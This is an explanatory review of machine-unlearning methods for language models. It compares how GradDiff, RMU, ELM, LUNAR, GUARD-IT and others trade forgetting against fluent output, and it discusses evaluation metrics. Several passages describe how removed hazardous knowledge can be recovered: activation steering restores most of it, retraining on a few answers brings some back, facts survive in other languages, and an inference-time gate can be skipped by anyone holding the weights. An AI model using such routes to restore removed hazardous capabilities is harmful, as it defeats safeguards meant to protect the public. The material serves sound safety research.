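| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

GradDiff ranked last of the eight methods when the score included privacy and first when it didn't. The retrained model, which is the ideal, scores only 0.31 for forgetting, presumably because any fluent model can predict many words of an ordinary sentence about an author. GradDiff's 0.97 is therefore a sign that something has gone wrong, but it is the best result on the forgetting scale.

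The privacy score detects this, but developers can rarely compute it because it requires a retrained model. Dorna and colleagues therefore call tuning on privacy impractical, and they chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone. So developers normally have to tune their methods with the kind of score that ranks GradDiff first.

The fluency score in the utility column penalizes gibberish only weakly. Suppose a model kept all its other knowledge but its answers on the forget set were only half as fluent as the original's. Its utility would be 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67. With a forgetting score of 0.97, its overall score without privacy would be 0.79, still higher than that of AltPO, a method that trains the model to write plausible alternative answers.

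Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, used the same classifier but reported its score separately. When they removed 5% of TOFU's authors from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, two versions of GradDiff beat their own method on the harmonic mean of forgetting and kept knowledge, even though the classifier gave the GradDiff answers an average probability of at most 0.06 of being clean text, compared with 0.83 for their method.

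### Forgetting and coherence move apart

Tang and Khanna measured what happens to both as unlearning becomes more forceful. They started with SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, and added a term that pulls together the model's activations for different versions of the same forget-set text and pushes them away from its activations for retain-set text. A weight, λ, sets the term's strength, and λ = 0 is plain SimNPO. They applied each setting to Llama-3.2-3B and collected its answers to all 400 forget-set questions.

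| λ | Probability of clean text | Share of the commonest four-word run | Combined unlearning score | Recovery after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.868 | 0.056 | 0.688 | 0.310 |
| 0.3 | 0.887 | 0.076 | 0.766 | 0.212 |
| 0.5 | 0.781 | 0.228 | 0.781 | 0.220 |
| 1.0 | 0.585 | 0.474 | 0.785 | 0.241 |
| 2.0 | 0.481 | 0.618 | 0.780 | 0.251 |

The second column is the average output of the gibberish classifier. The third is the most common four-word sequence's share of all four-word sequences, so a text that keeps repeating one phrase scores close to 1. The combined score is the harmonic mean of forgetting and kept knowledge. The last column shows how much of the removed knowledge came back when Tang and Khanna trained the model on 40 of the 400 removed answers, where 0 is none and 1 is all.

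Between λ = 0.5 and λ = 2, the combined score hardly changes, while the probability of clean text falls from 0.781 to 0.481 and repetition nearly triples. The differences in the combined score are smaller than chance variation, since it ranged from 0.785 to 0.795 when Tang and Khanna repeated the λ = 1 run with three random seeds. A developer who chose the highest score in the table would pick λ = 1 over λ = 0.5 for a gain of 0.004 and get a model that writes far worse. The answers degenerated, but the model did not refuse a question at any setting.

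Standard tests of retained abilities would not have revealed any of this. At λ = 1, the model scored 59.3% on MMLU, against 59.0% for plain SimNPO, and none of 13 general measures fell by more than 0.037.

Tang and Khanna acknowledge that their score is "blind to output usability", since degenerate text also avoids reproducing the removed answer. They argue that the gains at λ = 1 are still real, because the model also became harder to retrain and did better on a privacy measure. The table partly supports this, since recovery is lower at λ = 1 than for plain SimNPO. But recovery is lowest at λ = 0.3, where the text is slightly cleaner than plain SimNPO's. In this experiment, durable forgetting did not require gibberish, and the most coherent setting lowered the combined score by only 0.019.

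The weaker setting preserved less knowledge after repeated removal requests. When Tang and Khanna applied four requests in a row to Llama-2-7B on a collection of news articles, the score for retained knowledge at λ = 0.3 fell from 0.473 after the first request to 0.061 after the fourth, while at λ = 1 it fell only from 0.423 to 0.410. The sweep in the table covers one small model, one base method and a set of invented authors, so the best setting for hazardous biology could be quite different.

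### What the newer measures can miss

The gibberish classifier scores each answer, but researchers usually report the average. An average of 0.585 could mean that about four answers in ten are nonsense and the rest are fine, or that every answer is partly garbled. Researchers also choose the cut-off for an acceptable average. Turani and colleagues describe models with averages of 0.58 and 0.52 as just above their threshold for collapse. The λ = 1 model passes by that standard, although a single phrase makes up almost half of its four-word sequences. A clean answer may also still contain the removed fact. Turani and colleagues found that one rival method, GRUN, left their largest model fluent but scored at most 0.09 for forgetting.

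Repetition measures catch loops such as "always always always". *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) uses a version based on entropy, calculated over sequences of two and three words:

$$-\sum_k f(k)\log_2 f(k)$$

where *f*(*k*) is the share of all such sequences that sequence *k* makes up. Fifty repetitions of "always" contain only one distinct pair of words, so the entropy of the pairs is 0. A sentence of nine different words contains eight different pairs, which gives 3 bits. But nine words picked at random from a dictionary also give 3 bits, so the measure can't tell a sentence from a jumble of words.

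Short answers cause the opposite error. "She mainly writes in English" repeats nothing, but it has only two four-word sequences, so the most common one has a share of 50%. That is higher than the average for the λ = 1 model.

Perplexity under a separate model such as GPT-2 is better at detecting jumbled words, which are hard to predict, but worse at detecting loops. Suppose an answer repeats "always" 50 times, and the separate model gives the first one a probability of 1 in 1,000, the next two 1 in 10 each, and each of the remaining 47 a probability of 95%. The answer's perplexity is about 1.3, which is close to the minimum of 1 and much lower than that of ordinary prose. Reporting both repetition and perplexity can cover the main weakness of each.

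An unlearned model's own perplexity on existing text doesn't show what the model would write. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) divides the unlearned model's perplexity on a set of texts by the original model's, and treats a higher ratio on the forget set as compatible with successful unlearning. But the ratio would rise whether the model had lost the facts and still wrote well or had lost the ability to write about the subject.

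A language model judge can assess meaning as well as form. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* uses one to rate each answer from 0 to 5 for naturalness, and again for how much it differs from the original answer. "Always" should fail on naturalness, and "She mainly writes in English" should fail on difference, so the two ratings address both of ROUGE-L's errors. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) also replaces word matching with a judge. It asks each forget-set question in several wordings and keeps the worst result, so a leak counts even if only one wording reveals it.

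The judge's instructions matter, however. If researchers ask it only whether an answer contains the removed fact, it will pass gibberish just as ROUGE-L does. Researchers can also show a judge two answers to the same question and ask which is better. These comparisons are useful for ranking unlearning methods, but they give only an order, so one answer wins even if both are gibberish. If the instructions don't define "better", the judge may also prefer an answer that leaks the removed fact because it is more helpful.

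All of these measures depend on which answers the researchers collect and how much of each. *CRISP* (2025) tests fluency where it is most likely to fail, using 100 unfinished passages on biosecurity and 100 on cybersecurity that cover both harmful and general topics. The model continues each passage for at most 50 tokens. That is long enough to detect an immediate breakdown but could miss a gradual one, since the advice about bacteria still made sense after its first sentence.

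## How can a model be made to answer fluently about what it has unlearned?

Developers who want readable answers on a removed subject have to decide what the model should write instead, then train it to write that without making its other answers worse. The replacement text can come from people, the model's own refusals, or an altered copy of the model.

### The complaint against gibberish

In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) criticize unlearning methods for lacking "controllability". They want an unlearned model to state plainly that it can't answer, in coherent text that fits the question. In their view, models fail at this when they invent facts, give the same rigid reply to everything, or write nonsense.

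Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, say the model produces nonsense because RMU sets no target for its text. They ask for "seamlessness", meaning that the model still produces fluent text when prompted about the removed subject.

In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that gibberish is a security problem because it reveals that a model has undergone unlearning, and the removed information may still be extractable. They think the information can remain extractable because existing methods leave intact many of the links between words that a model uses to retrieve a fact.

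Peleg and colleagues object on ethical and legal grounds to unlearning methods that only suppress an answer, because developers cannot control what replaces it. They removed knowledge of Britney Spears's conservatorship from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and asked which 2007 incident became the defining media image of her crisis. The correct answer is that she shaved her head. The model unlearned with PDU wrote a broken string of names and dates. The models unlearned with GradDiff and NPO invented scandals about her, which is arguably worse than gibberish because a reader might believe them.

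The critics don't agree on what should replace the gibberish. The usual ideal is a model that never saw the forget set, but such a model often guesses. Shen and colleagues asked one for the date of a fictitious contract it had never seen and counted its wrong answer as a fault, so a model that met their standard would behave differently from the ideal. Gandikota and colleagues accept any coherent text that the original model would not classify as showing knowledge of the subject, so a wrong guess would pass.

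### Replacement answers

The most direct way is to write new text and train the model on it. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich did this in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), an early attempt to remove a whole subject from a language model. They first trained a copy of the model further on the Harry Potter books. Words that the copy predicted much more strongly than the original did were probably specific to the series, so they replaced these words with generic ones and trained the original model on the altered text. To invent an example, a passage in which Harry plays Quidditch might become one in which he plays football.

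Gandikota and colleagues later tested the published model, a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Its text about Harry Potter was as fluent as the original's (perplexity 3.4 versus 3.6). But it still answered 58.6% of four-choice questions about the books correctly, compared with 66.4% before unlearning. If we correct for guessing, it kept about four-fifths of the knowledge the test measured.

A simpler replacement is a stock reply such as "I don't know". Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, gave the model two answers to each forget-set question, an "I don't know" reply and the true answer, and trained it to prefer the first. Their training method was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Let *r*<sub>+</sub> be the probability that the model now gives to the stock reply, divided by the probability that it gave before training, and let *r*<sub>−</sub> be the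 same ratio for the true answer. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \ln\left(1 + \left(\frac{r_-}{r_+}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

NPO is DPO without the preferred answer, so its loss can reward a collapse into gibberish. Suppose β is 1 and the model collapses, making the stock reply and the true answer both a hundred times less probable. The NPO loss falls from 1.39 to 0.02, while the DPO loss stays at 0.69 because the ratio between the two answers' probabilities hasn't changed.

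But DPO doesn't guarantee good text. If the stock reply becomes ten times less probable and the true answer a thousand times less, the DPO loss drops to 0.01, even though the model is now less likely to give either. Shen and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model what type of books a fictitious author writes, and it replied, "They can't... they just can't write about that stuff."

Stock replies can also spread to questions that the model should still answer. Zare Zade and colleagues removed 10% of the fictitious authors in TOFU with several methods. Their utility score combines the quality of the model's answers about the other authors, real authors and world facts, and their forgetting score does the same for the removed authors. Both run from 0 to 100, and higher is better:

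| Method | Utility | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.9 | 3.2 |
| NPO | 56.6 | 73.0 |
| DPO with stock replies | 0.0 | 74.3 |
| Stock replies, with extra protection for other answers | 74.2 | 61.3 |
| Attention smoothing | 73.8 | 78.7 |

The DPO model's utility is a harmonic mean, so one component near zero could have brought it to zero even if the model got other things right. Still, the score fits their complaint that fixed replies can make a model "overly ignorant". A model that has seen hundreds of questions about authors paired with "I don't know" may learn to say it about every author. Extra protection for the other answers prevented this but weakened the forgetting.

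A model may still hold the knowledge even when it gives a stock reply in the right places. Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B the TOFU facts about fictional authors in one of five languages, then unlearned 1% of those authors in the same or another language. They asked questions in each language, and a separate model judged whether the answers had the same meaning as the true ones. With everything in English, the score fell from 93 to 3. When the model had learned the facts in German but unlearned them in English, its score on German questions fell only from 90 to 49. For Turkish, it fell from 99 to 44.

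They also found that unlearning mainly changed the later layers, which turn the model's internal representations into words of a particular language. They recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma-2-9B by adding a single vector to the activations while the model ran. This required no further training and none of the removed data, but someone who can only send prompts couldn't do it.

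Peleg and colleagues designed JensUn++ to repair the refusals of its predecessor, JensUn, which trains the model towards the reply "No idea" using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69), so it can't overwhelm the retain loss by growing without limit, as the loss in gradient ascent can. But JensUn's models often started the reply and then drifted into other text. When asked about an incident in 2007, the JensUn model repeated "No doubt's lead singer, Gwen Stefani", apparently because it continued the "No" of its refusal as the name of the rock band No Doubt.

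JensUn++ uses a new loss for the refusal text and adds a training step that mixes in prefixes to encourage the model to refuse. It also adjusts the balance between forgetting and retaining during training, and pairs each kind of forget question with a difficult kind of retain question. A model unlearned with JensUn++ answered the same question with "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information."

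After training on the SUITE data, JensUn forgot as thoroughly as JensUn++ and scored only 1.4 points lower on the harmless questions. The main gain from JensUn++ is in how its answers read, which these scores barely reflect.

JensUn++'s refusals still depend on good training data. When Peleg and colleagues used the simpler dataset, the JensUn++ model, like the RMU model, correctly answered none of the harmless questions closest to the Challenger disaster. So a method that produces polite refusals can over-forget, just as one that produces gibberish can.

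### Meaningful directions

RMU moves activations towards a random vector, which almost certainly means nothing to the model. *Beyond Forgetting* contains a proof of this for models with many activations per token. If *w* is a direction of length 1 that stands for some concept and *u* is a random direction of length 1 in *d* dimensions, then

$$P\big(|\cos(u, w)| \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

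as long as ε is not too small. With Zephyr-7B's 4,096 activations per token, the chance that the cosine is larger than 0.1 in either direction is less than 3 in a billion. The random direction is nearly at right angles to the concept.

The proof assumes that all directions are equally likely, which isn't quite true of RMU. Its vector consists of numbers between 0 and 1, so it always points within about 30 degrees of the direction in which all activations are equal. That direction is unlikely to represent a useful concept either, so the conclusion probably still holds.

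*Beyond Forgetting* replaces the random direction with a meaningful one. To find it, the researchers collect prompts that express a concept, such as truthfulness, and matching prompts that don't. They then train a simple classifier to separate the two groups by their activations. The classifier's weights, rescaled to length 1, give the direction *w*. If *h*<sub>0</sub> stands for the original model's activations on a forget text and *h* for the new ones, the forget loss is the average of

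$$\lVert h - (h_0 + c\,w)\rVert_2^2$$

where *c* is again a constant that sets the strength. RMU's target would be *c*·*u* alone. This version keeps the original activations and adds the concept on top, so all forget texts shift in the same direction but stay different from one another.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the same loss uses a truthfulness direction and when it uses a random one. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often answer with a misconception.

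| Model | Direction | WMDP | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None (original) | 54.4 | 58.4 | 39.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | Random | 25.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Zephyr-7B | Truthfulness | 28.2 | 54.9 | 44.9 |
| Mistral-7B | None (original) | 55.7 | 59.6 | 28.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Random | 25.5 | 53.6 | 28.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Truthfulness | 25.0 | 53.0 | 34.1 |

The meaningful direction removed about as much hazardous knowledge as the random one, and it raised the TruthfulQA score by about six points in both models. A judge model often rated the steered models' answers to WMDP questions as more coherent, but their answers to MMLU questions as worse.

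The gain on TruthfulQA is also a reason for caution. Those questions have little to do with bioweapons or software exploits, so the steering must have affected answers outside the forget domain. This side effect was larger when the researchers used a direction from negative to positive sentiment. The original Zephyr-7B recognised 82.5% of negative film reviews as negative. With the sentiment direction the figure was 43.9%, and with a random direction it was 77.1%. A direction chosen for its effect on forget-domain answers may have the same effect on answers about films.

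Shen and colleagues choose a direction that leads to one behaviour, the model's own way of saying that it can't answer. Their method, LUNAR, needs a set of reference prompts that the original model already declines. These can be harmful requests, or questions about invented countries, creatures and laws. The method subtracts the average activations on the forget set from the average on the reference prompts, and adds the difference to each forget text's activations to get the target:

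$$r = \bar a_{\text{reference}} - \bar a_{\text{forget}}, \qquad a_{\text{target}} = a + r$$

In the example with two activations per token, the two questions about hazardous biology had the activations (1, 2) and (2, −1), with an average of (1.5, 0.5). Suppose the prompts that the model declines have an average of (−2, 3). Then *r* is (−3.5, 2.5), and the two targets are (−2.5, 4.5) and (−1.5, 1.5). The targets have the same average as the declined prompts, but they are as far apart as the original activations. Later layers can therefore still distinguish the questions, so the model can decline each one with a relevant response.

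LUNAR adjusts only one weight matrix, at the end of the feed-forward block in a chosen layer. To choose the layer, Shen and colleagues generate answers with each candidate and score how close the answers are in meaning to an admission of not knowing. They then subtract the answers' similarity to unrelated excuses, such as a claim that the question is dangerous. An earlier method, which detects refusals by a high probability of "I" as the first token, sometimes led them to a layer where the model just wrote "I" repeatedly.

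They tested LUNAR on PISTOL, a set of questions about contracts between fictitious companies. Asked for the date of a removed contract, the LUNAR version of Llama-2-7B replied that it could not determine the date, and it repeated the names of both companies. The NPO version invented a date. Shen and colleagues combine forgetting and retention in one score, where *F* is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answers on the forget set and *R* is the same for the retain set:

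$$\text{deviation} = 100\sqrt{F^2 + (1-R)^2}$$

Lower scores are better. LUNAR scored 7.8, DPO 22.8 and NPO 39.8. A model trained without the contract, which is the ideal result, scored 34.1, although it kept everything it was supposed to keep (*R* was 1.0). It did worse than LUNAR and DPO only because its guesses shared some words with the true answers, so a refusal can score better on this scale than the ideal model does.

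LUNAR can work only if the model can already decline a question. Shen and colleagues found that pretrained models are more likely to respond that they don't know about invented things than models trained further on a new dataset. Repeated use of LUNAR also lowers retention a little. Removing a second contract reduced the retention score from 0.92 to 0.85 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.94 to 0.78 for Qwen2-7B, though NPO's score fell much further on Llama-2-7B, from 0.88 to 0.42.

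### Fluency as part of the training goal

Gandikota and colleagues designed a method that sets a target for the text itself. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) relies on the fact that a model writes differently if its prompt begins "As an expert in bioweapons" or "As a novice in bioweapons". By comparing the two, the method estimates which words reveal expertise and trains the model away from them. If *P* is the original model's probability for a token *x* after some text, the target is

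$$P_{\text{target}}(x) \propto P(x)\left(\frac{P(x \mid \text{novice})}{P(x \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

where η sets the strength, and the symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. For a harmless illustration with invented figures, suppose the text is "The illness spreads by", only three next words are possible, and η is 1:

| Next word | Original | Expert prefix | Novice prefix | Target |
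|---|---|---|---|---|
| aerosol | 50% | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| touch | 20% | 10% | 40% | 58% |
| coughing | 30% | 30% | 50% | 36% |

Ordinary words almost entirely replace the technical one, so the sentence still makes sense. RMU differs mainly in that its loss doesn't favour one word over another.

The loss has three terms. The erase term trains the model towards the target probabilities on 5,000 short passages from the biology forget set and 1,000 from the cybersecurity one. The retain term keeps the model's predictions on unrelated text close to the original model's. The fluency term trains the model on a continuation of each forget-set prompt. The method generates these continuations using the target probabilities, starting from a line that proposes a more cheerful topic. Training changes only a small set of weights added to layers 4 to 7 of Zephyr-7B.

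Removing one term at a time shows what each does in Zephyr-7B. Without the erase term, the WMDP biology score was 64.8%, about the same as the original model's. Without the retain term, MMLU fell to 23.6%, no better than guessing. Without the fluency term, the model unlearned the subject and kept most of its MMLU score, but it wrote gibberish when asked about that subject, and the perplexity of its answers rose from 11.0 to 29.8.

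The erase term alone produces gibberish, even though its target was supposed to be sensible text, possibly because Gandikota and colleagues set the strength, η, to 500. Taken literally, the formula then puts almost all the probability on whichever word a novice favours most relative to an expert, however unlikely the word was to begin with. In the table, that word would always be "touch". In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it could easily be one that makes no sense in the sentence.

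The fluency term was unnecessary in larger models. Without it, Qwen2.5-32B's answers had a perplexity of 5.1 instead of 4.8, and Llama-3-70B's had a perplexity of 4.3 instead of 4.8. Gandikota and colleagues suggest this is because larger models distinguish expert from novice writing more precisely.

They compared ELM with RMU by having each model write up to 500 tokens in response to WMDP questions and measuring the perplexity of the text with another model, Llama-3.1-8B:

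| Model | WMDP biology: RMU | WMDP biology: ELM | MMLU: RMU | MMLU: ELM | Perplexity: original | Perplexity: RMU | Perplexity: ELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 30.5 | 29.7 | 57.5 | 56.6 | 6.0 | 24.8 | 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5 | 28.7 | 27.1 | 55.4 | 10.5 | 29.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.4 | 33.3 | 40.1 | 57.2 | 9.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 46.2 | 32.2 | 56.5 | 61.6 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 7.4 |

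On Zephyr-7B, ELM removed as much knowledge as RMU and left the model writing much more predictable text (lower perplexity), though still less predictable than the original model's. On the two Llama-3 models, the text was more predictable after RMU than after ELM, which contradicts the general claim that ELM is more fluent. But RMU also removed much less knowledge from those models, so their text may have been more predictable partly because they were still answering normally or repeating themselves.

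The RMU runs on the Llama-3 models may not have been a fair test. Gandikota and colleagues kept RMU's target at length 6.5 for every model, although RMU fails when the target is too short. Chen and colleagues used a length of 45 for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, and they removed more of the hazardous knowledge and lowered MMLU scores less.

Zephyr-7B is therefore the clearest case for ELM, and a measurement of the activations helps explain why. RMU and ELM both disturb the size of the activations on forget-set text in the early layers. The disturbance lasts through all the later layers with RMU, but with ELM it fades by the middle of the network, so the layers that produce the text receive activations of normal size.

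ELM's fluent text doesn't always make sense. When Gandikota and colleagues asked how a difference between two families of viruses affects vaccine development, the output included "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant", followed by a statement that the subject sounded too dangerous to pursue. A question about the Epstein–Barr virus led to a ramble about computer viruses and the video game *Duke Nukem Forever*. Perplexity doesn't detect this lack of meaning, which Gandikota and colleagues list among ELM's limitations.

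Zare Zade and colleagues get their target from a blurred copy of the model, with no new text or prefixes. In each layer, attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. A model gives each earlier token a score, and a function named softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Attention smoothing divides the scores by a temperature τ first:

$$\text{weight}_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

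With scores of 4, 2 and 0, the weights at τ = 1 are 87%, 12% and 2%, so the model attends almost entirely to one earlier token. At τ = 2 they are 67%, 24% and 9%, and at τ = 4 they are 51%, 31% and 19%. As τ grows, the model loses the ability to pick out the word it needs.

Zare Zade and colleagues expected this to damage facts more than grammar. To recall that an author comes from Brussels, a model has to connect the city with the right name, perhaps many tokens back, but it can predict "in" after "born" from the neighbouring word alone. They had GPT-4o label the words in TOFU's answers as factual or grammatical, and measured the blurred model's loss on each group. As the temperature rose, the loss increased much faster on the factual words than on the grammatical ones.

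The blurred model then serves as a teacher. The original model learns to match the teacher's predictions on the forget set, while a retain loss protects its other answers. Since the teacher still predicts grammatical words fairly well, the student should too. In an invented example, a question about the author's birthplace might produce "She was born in a small town", which is grammatical but lacks the removed fact.

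The temperature has to suit the task. If it is too low, the unlearned model keeps the facts, and if it is very high, each attention head averages all the preceding tokens and the teacher writes nonsense. In the TOFU comparison, a suitable temperature gave the best forgetting score, 78.7, and a utility of 73.8, close to the original model's 75.9. Both scores penalize repetitive output.

### Acting only when needed

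Developers can leave the model's weights unchanged and alter its activations only when someone asks about the removed subject. Turani and colleagues do this with GUARD-IT, which sits between the user and the model and determines for each prompt whether to alter the activations.

Before deployment, GUARD-IT uses a small separate program to turn each forget-set document into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and groups similar documents into clusters. For each cluster, it stores the average activations that the documents produce in an early layer of the model. When a prompt arrives, the same program compares it with the clusters. If its cosine similarity to every cluster is below 0.55, the model runs unchanged. Otherwise, GUARD-IT alters the model's activations.

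The alteration works in two steps. If *p* is the average for the matching clusters and *h*<sub>r</sub> is the average on retained text, GUARD-IT first removes from *p* the part that it shares with *h*<sub>r</sub>:

$$v = p - \frac{p \cdot h_r}{\lVert h_r\rVert^2}\,h_r$$

GUARD-IT then stretches *v* to the usual length of the activations, subtracts a fraction of it from the current activations, and rescales the result to the activations' original length. With two activations per token again, if *p* = (3, 4) and *h*<sub>r</sub> = (0, 5), removing the shared part, (0, 4), from *p* leaves *v* = (3, 0). If the usual length is 5, stretching *v* gives (5, 0). With a strength of 0.2, an activation of (3, 4) becomes (2, 4), which is about (2.2, 4.5) after rescaling.

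The activation has turned by about 10 degrees and still has length 5, whereas the activations in RMU's two-number example grew to more than four times their original length. Turani and colleagues argue that changes in length upset the later layers, so a rotation should leave the text readable. The experiments support this. On three Llama models with one to eight billion parameters and two sizes of forget set, the gibberish classifier put the average probability that GUARD-IT's answers about removed authors were clean text above 0.80, and general usefulness stayed within 0.01 of the unmodified model's. None of eight further tests on Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, two model families from 2026, ended in collapse.

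The method needs the comparison program, or gate. When Turani and colleagues applied a single vector to every prompt, the usefulness of the one-billion-parameter model fell to zero. They also tried keeping the gate but replacing the rotation with an instruction in the prompt to refuse. When they removed 1% of the authors, this version had a forgetting score of 0.13, compared with 0.68 for the rotation. The score depends partly on the probability the model assigns to the true answer, which a refusal need not change. But the model apparently often failed to follow the instruction too, since its answers shared most of their words with the removed ones (a ROUGE-L of 0.80, compared with 0.50).

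GUARD-IT comes close to the ideal in some tests. Turani and colleagues used a statistical test to compare how the steered model and a model that never saw the removed authors rate right and wrong answers about them. For 1% of the authors, the test detected no difference between the two in the one- and three-billion-parameter Llama models. For 5%, it detected a clear difference in the comparison with the refusal instruction (*p* = 0.0014). Well-formed answers also kept much of the original wording, so a score of 0.50 might mean that the model kept the sentence and changed the fact, or that some facts survived.

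To handle a new removal request, developers only have to rebuild the stored clusters, which takes between one and eleven minutes on one graphics processor. However, the removed knowledge stays in the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without GUARD-IT. Turani and colleagues therefore recommend the method for models whose developers keep the weights private.

### One harmless question, several answers

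Suppose developers have used each method to remove hazardous biology from the same model, and a student asks, "What is the difference between a virus and a bacterium?" Ideally the model would answer correctly, and it might still do so after any of the methods. If the training damaged its handling of such questions, the replies would probably resemble these invented examples, which are based on how the methods behaved in the experiments:

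| Method | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| RMU, for comparison | A virus is smaller than the the a bacter and (answer) the |
| Stock replies or JensUn++ | I'm afraid I can't verify that. |
| LUNAR | I'm sorry, but I don't have information about the difference between a virus and a bacterium. |
| ELM | Viruses are the ones in computers, maybe. Let's talk about something more fun. |
| Attention smoothing | A virus is a small thing that lives in the body, and a bacterium is another. |
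| GUARD-IT, if the gate stays closed | A virus can reproduce only inside a living cell, but most bacteria can reproduce on their own. |

Steering a model towards a concept, as in *Beyond Forgetting*, produces answers that vary with the concept the developers choose. If they steer towards positive sentiment, the student might read that viruses and bacteria are both wonderful.

GUARD-IT is the only method in the table that could give the original model's answer word for word, since it leaves the model untouched below the threshold. But its gate relies on a small program that places texts on the same subject close together, whatever their wording or intent. With a forget set of virology papers, a school question about viruses might well score above 0.55. GUARD-IT would then rotate the activations as it would for a dangerous request, and the student would probably get a fluent sentence that gives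 the wrong difference.

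## Is fluent ignorance better than evident gibberish?

The student who asks about viruses and bacteria might get broken text from one unlearned model and a fluent but wrong sentence from another. Neither reply answers her question, but she is less likely to notice the problem with the second. Which failure developers should prefer depends on who reads the reply and whether the removal has to stay secret.

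### What the harmless user gets

Honest users who get gibberish can't tell whether to rephrase the question or give up. With a plain statement that the model can't answer, they would at least know to look elsewhere.

This argument favors clear admissions of ignorance, though, and only some fluent methods produce them. Fluent text can also contain an invented fact that a user may act on, while nobody would act on a string of Bs. A model can also refuse politely and still over-forget, as JensUn++ did.

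Whether a model can use information in its prompt matters more to users than whether its replies are fluent or gibberish. *Deep Ignorance* describes an experiment in which a language model wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each hard for a non-expert to answer alone but trivial with the abstract. Models trained without the filtered biology did well when the prompt included the abstract. Models treated with circuit breaking, which reroutes and scrambles activations, did badly even with the abstract.

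A student who pasted in a virology abstract and asked what it reported could get help from the filtered model, which lacks the facts but can still read about the subject. The researchers count the other model's failure at this task as a benefit, because a search tool could feed hazardous details to a filtered model. They also suggest that a company could use the filtered model's ability to read supplied text by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. The same test would suit fluent unlearning methods. A model that says it can't determine a contract's date should still be able to find the date in a contract the user supplies.

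### The Streisand effect

The security argument for fluency is that gibberish on only one subject reveals what the developers tried to hide. Researchers call this the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, applied the term to image classifiers. They trained small networks to recognise the faces of ten celebrities, then tried to make the networks forget either 100 photographs of one person or all the photographs of that person. For comparison, they retrained a network without those photographs. The table shows the percentage of the forgotten photographs that each network misidentified:

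| Network | 100 photographs forgotten | All the person's photographs forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained without them | 15.3 | 100 |
| Further training with random names on them | 6.0 | 90.2 |
| Person deleted from the possible answers | 100 | 100 |
| Noise added to the weights | 8.0 | 100 |

The retrained network still recognised the person in about 85% of the 100 photographs left out of its training, because it had learned the face from other photographs. A network that gets all 100 wrong therefore behaves differently from one trained without them. If the training data contains no photographs of the person, failing on all 100 is the correct result.

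The method that used random names also left the network about as uncertain on the forgotten photographs as if it were guessing, which the retrained network was not. Golatkar and colleagues concluded that an attacker may learn more about the photographs from a network treated this way than from the untouched network. The treated network also relearned the photographs quickly, which suggests that its weights still held most of the information.

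RMU has a similar profile, since it raises a model's uncertainty on the forget domain and leaves some of the knowledge recoverable. *BLADE* makes high uncertainty the goal. Its loss stops pushing on a token only when the model's entropy reaches 70% of the maximum possible. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that is the same uncertainty as an even choice among

$$128{,}000^{0.7} \approx 3{,}800$$

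tokens. A model that had simply never read about a novelist would usually have a much better idea of the next word, because most words in a sentence about a novelist are ordinary ones.

Later writers have used the term more broadly. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) uses it for any large difference from a retrained model that reveals the forgotten data through unusual behaviour. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) uses it for large shifts in the weights that an attacker might detect. Under the first definition, gibberish almost always qualifies, but so does a polite refusal when a retrained model would have guessed.

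The comparison with image classifiers is imperfect, since a classifier can only choose a label and can't write nonsense. The effect is probably easier to see in a language model, because anyone can type a question about viruses. An attacker needed the forgotten photographs to notice the odd confidence in Golatkar's networks.

### When the removed subject is public

The danger that Chen and colleagues see in detection was slight for the RMU models used in most of these experiments, because their gibberish revealed almost nothing that was not already public. Li and colleagues had named the unlearned subjects and released the models. According to *Deep Ignorance*, researchers could also register to download the biology forget set of 24,453 documents, and the public test questions fall under headings such as dual-use virology and viral vector research.

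Even if developers said nothing about the unlearning, an attacker who wanted hazardous biology would have little reason to look for a model that had lost it, because an intact model of similar ability would be more useful. Gibberish becomes valuable as a signal only if the unlearned model is clearly more capable than every intact model the attacker can get.

The name of the subject is also the easiest part of the information to get. *Deep Ignorance* argues that finding good training text may be the hardest part of teaching a model hazardous biology. It notes that Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and questions, which are only a fairly harmless proxy for hazardous knowledge.

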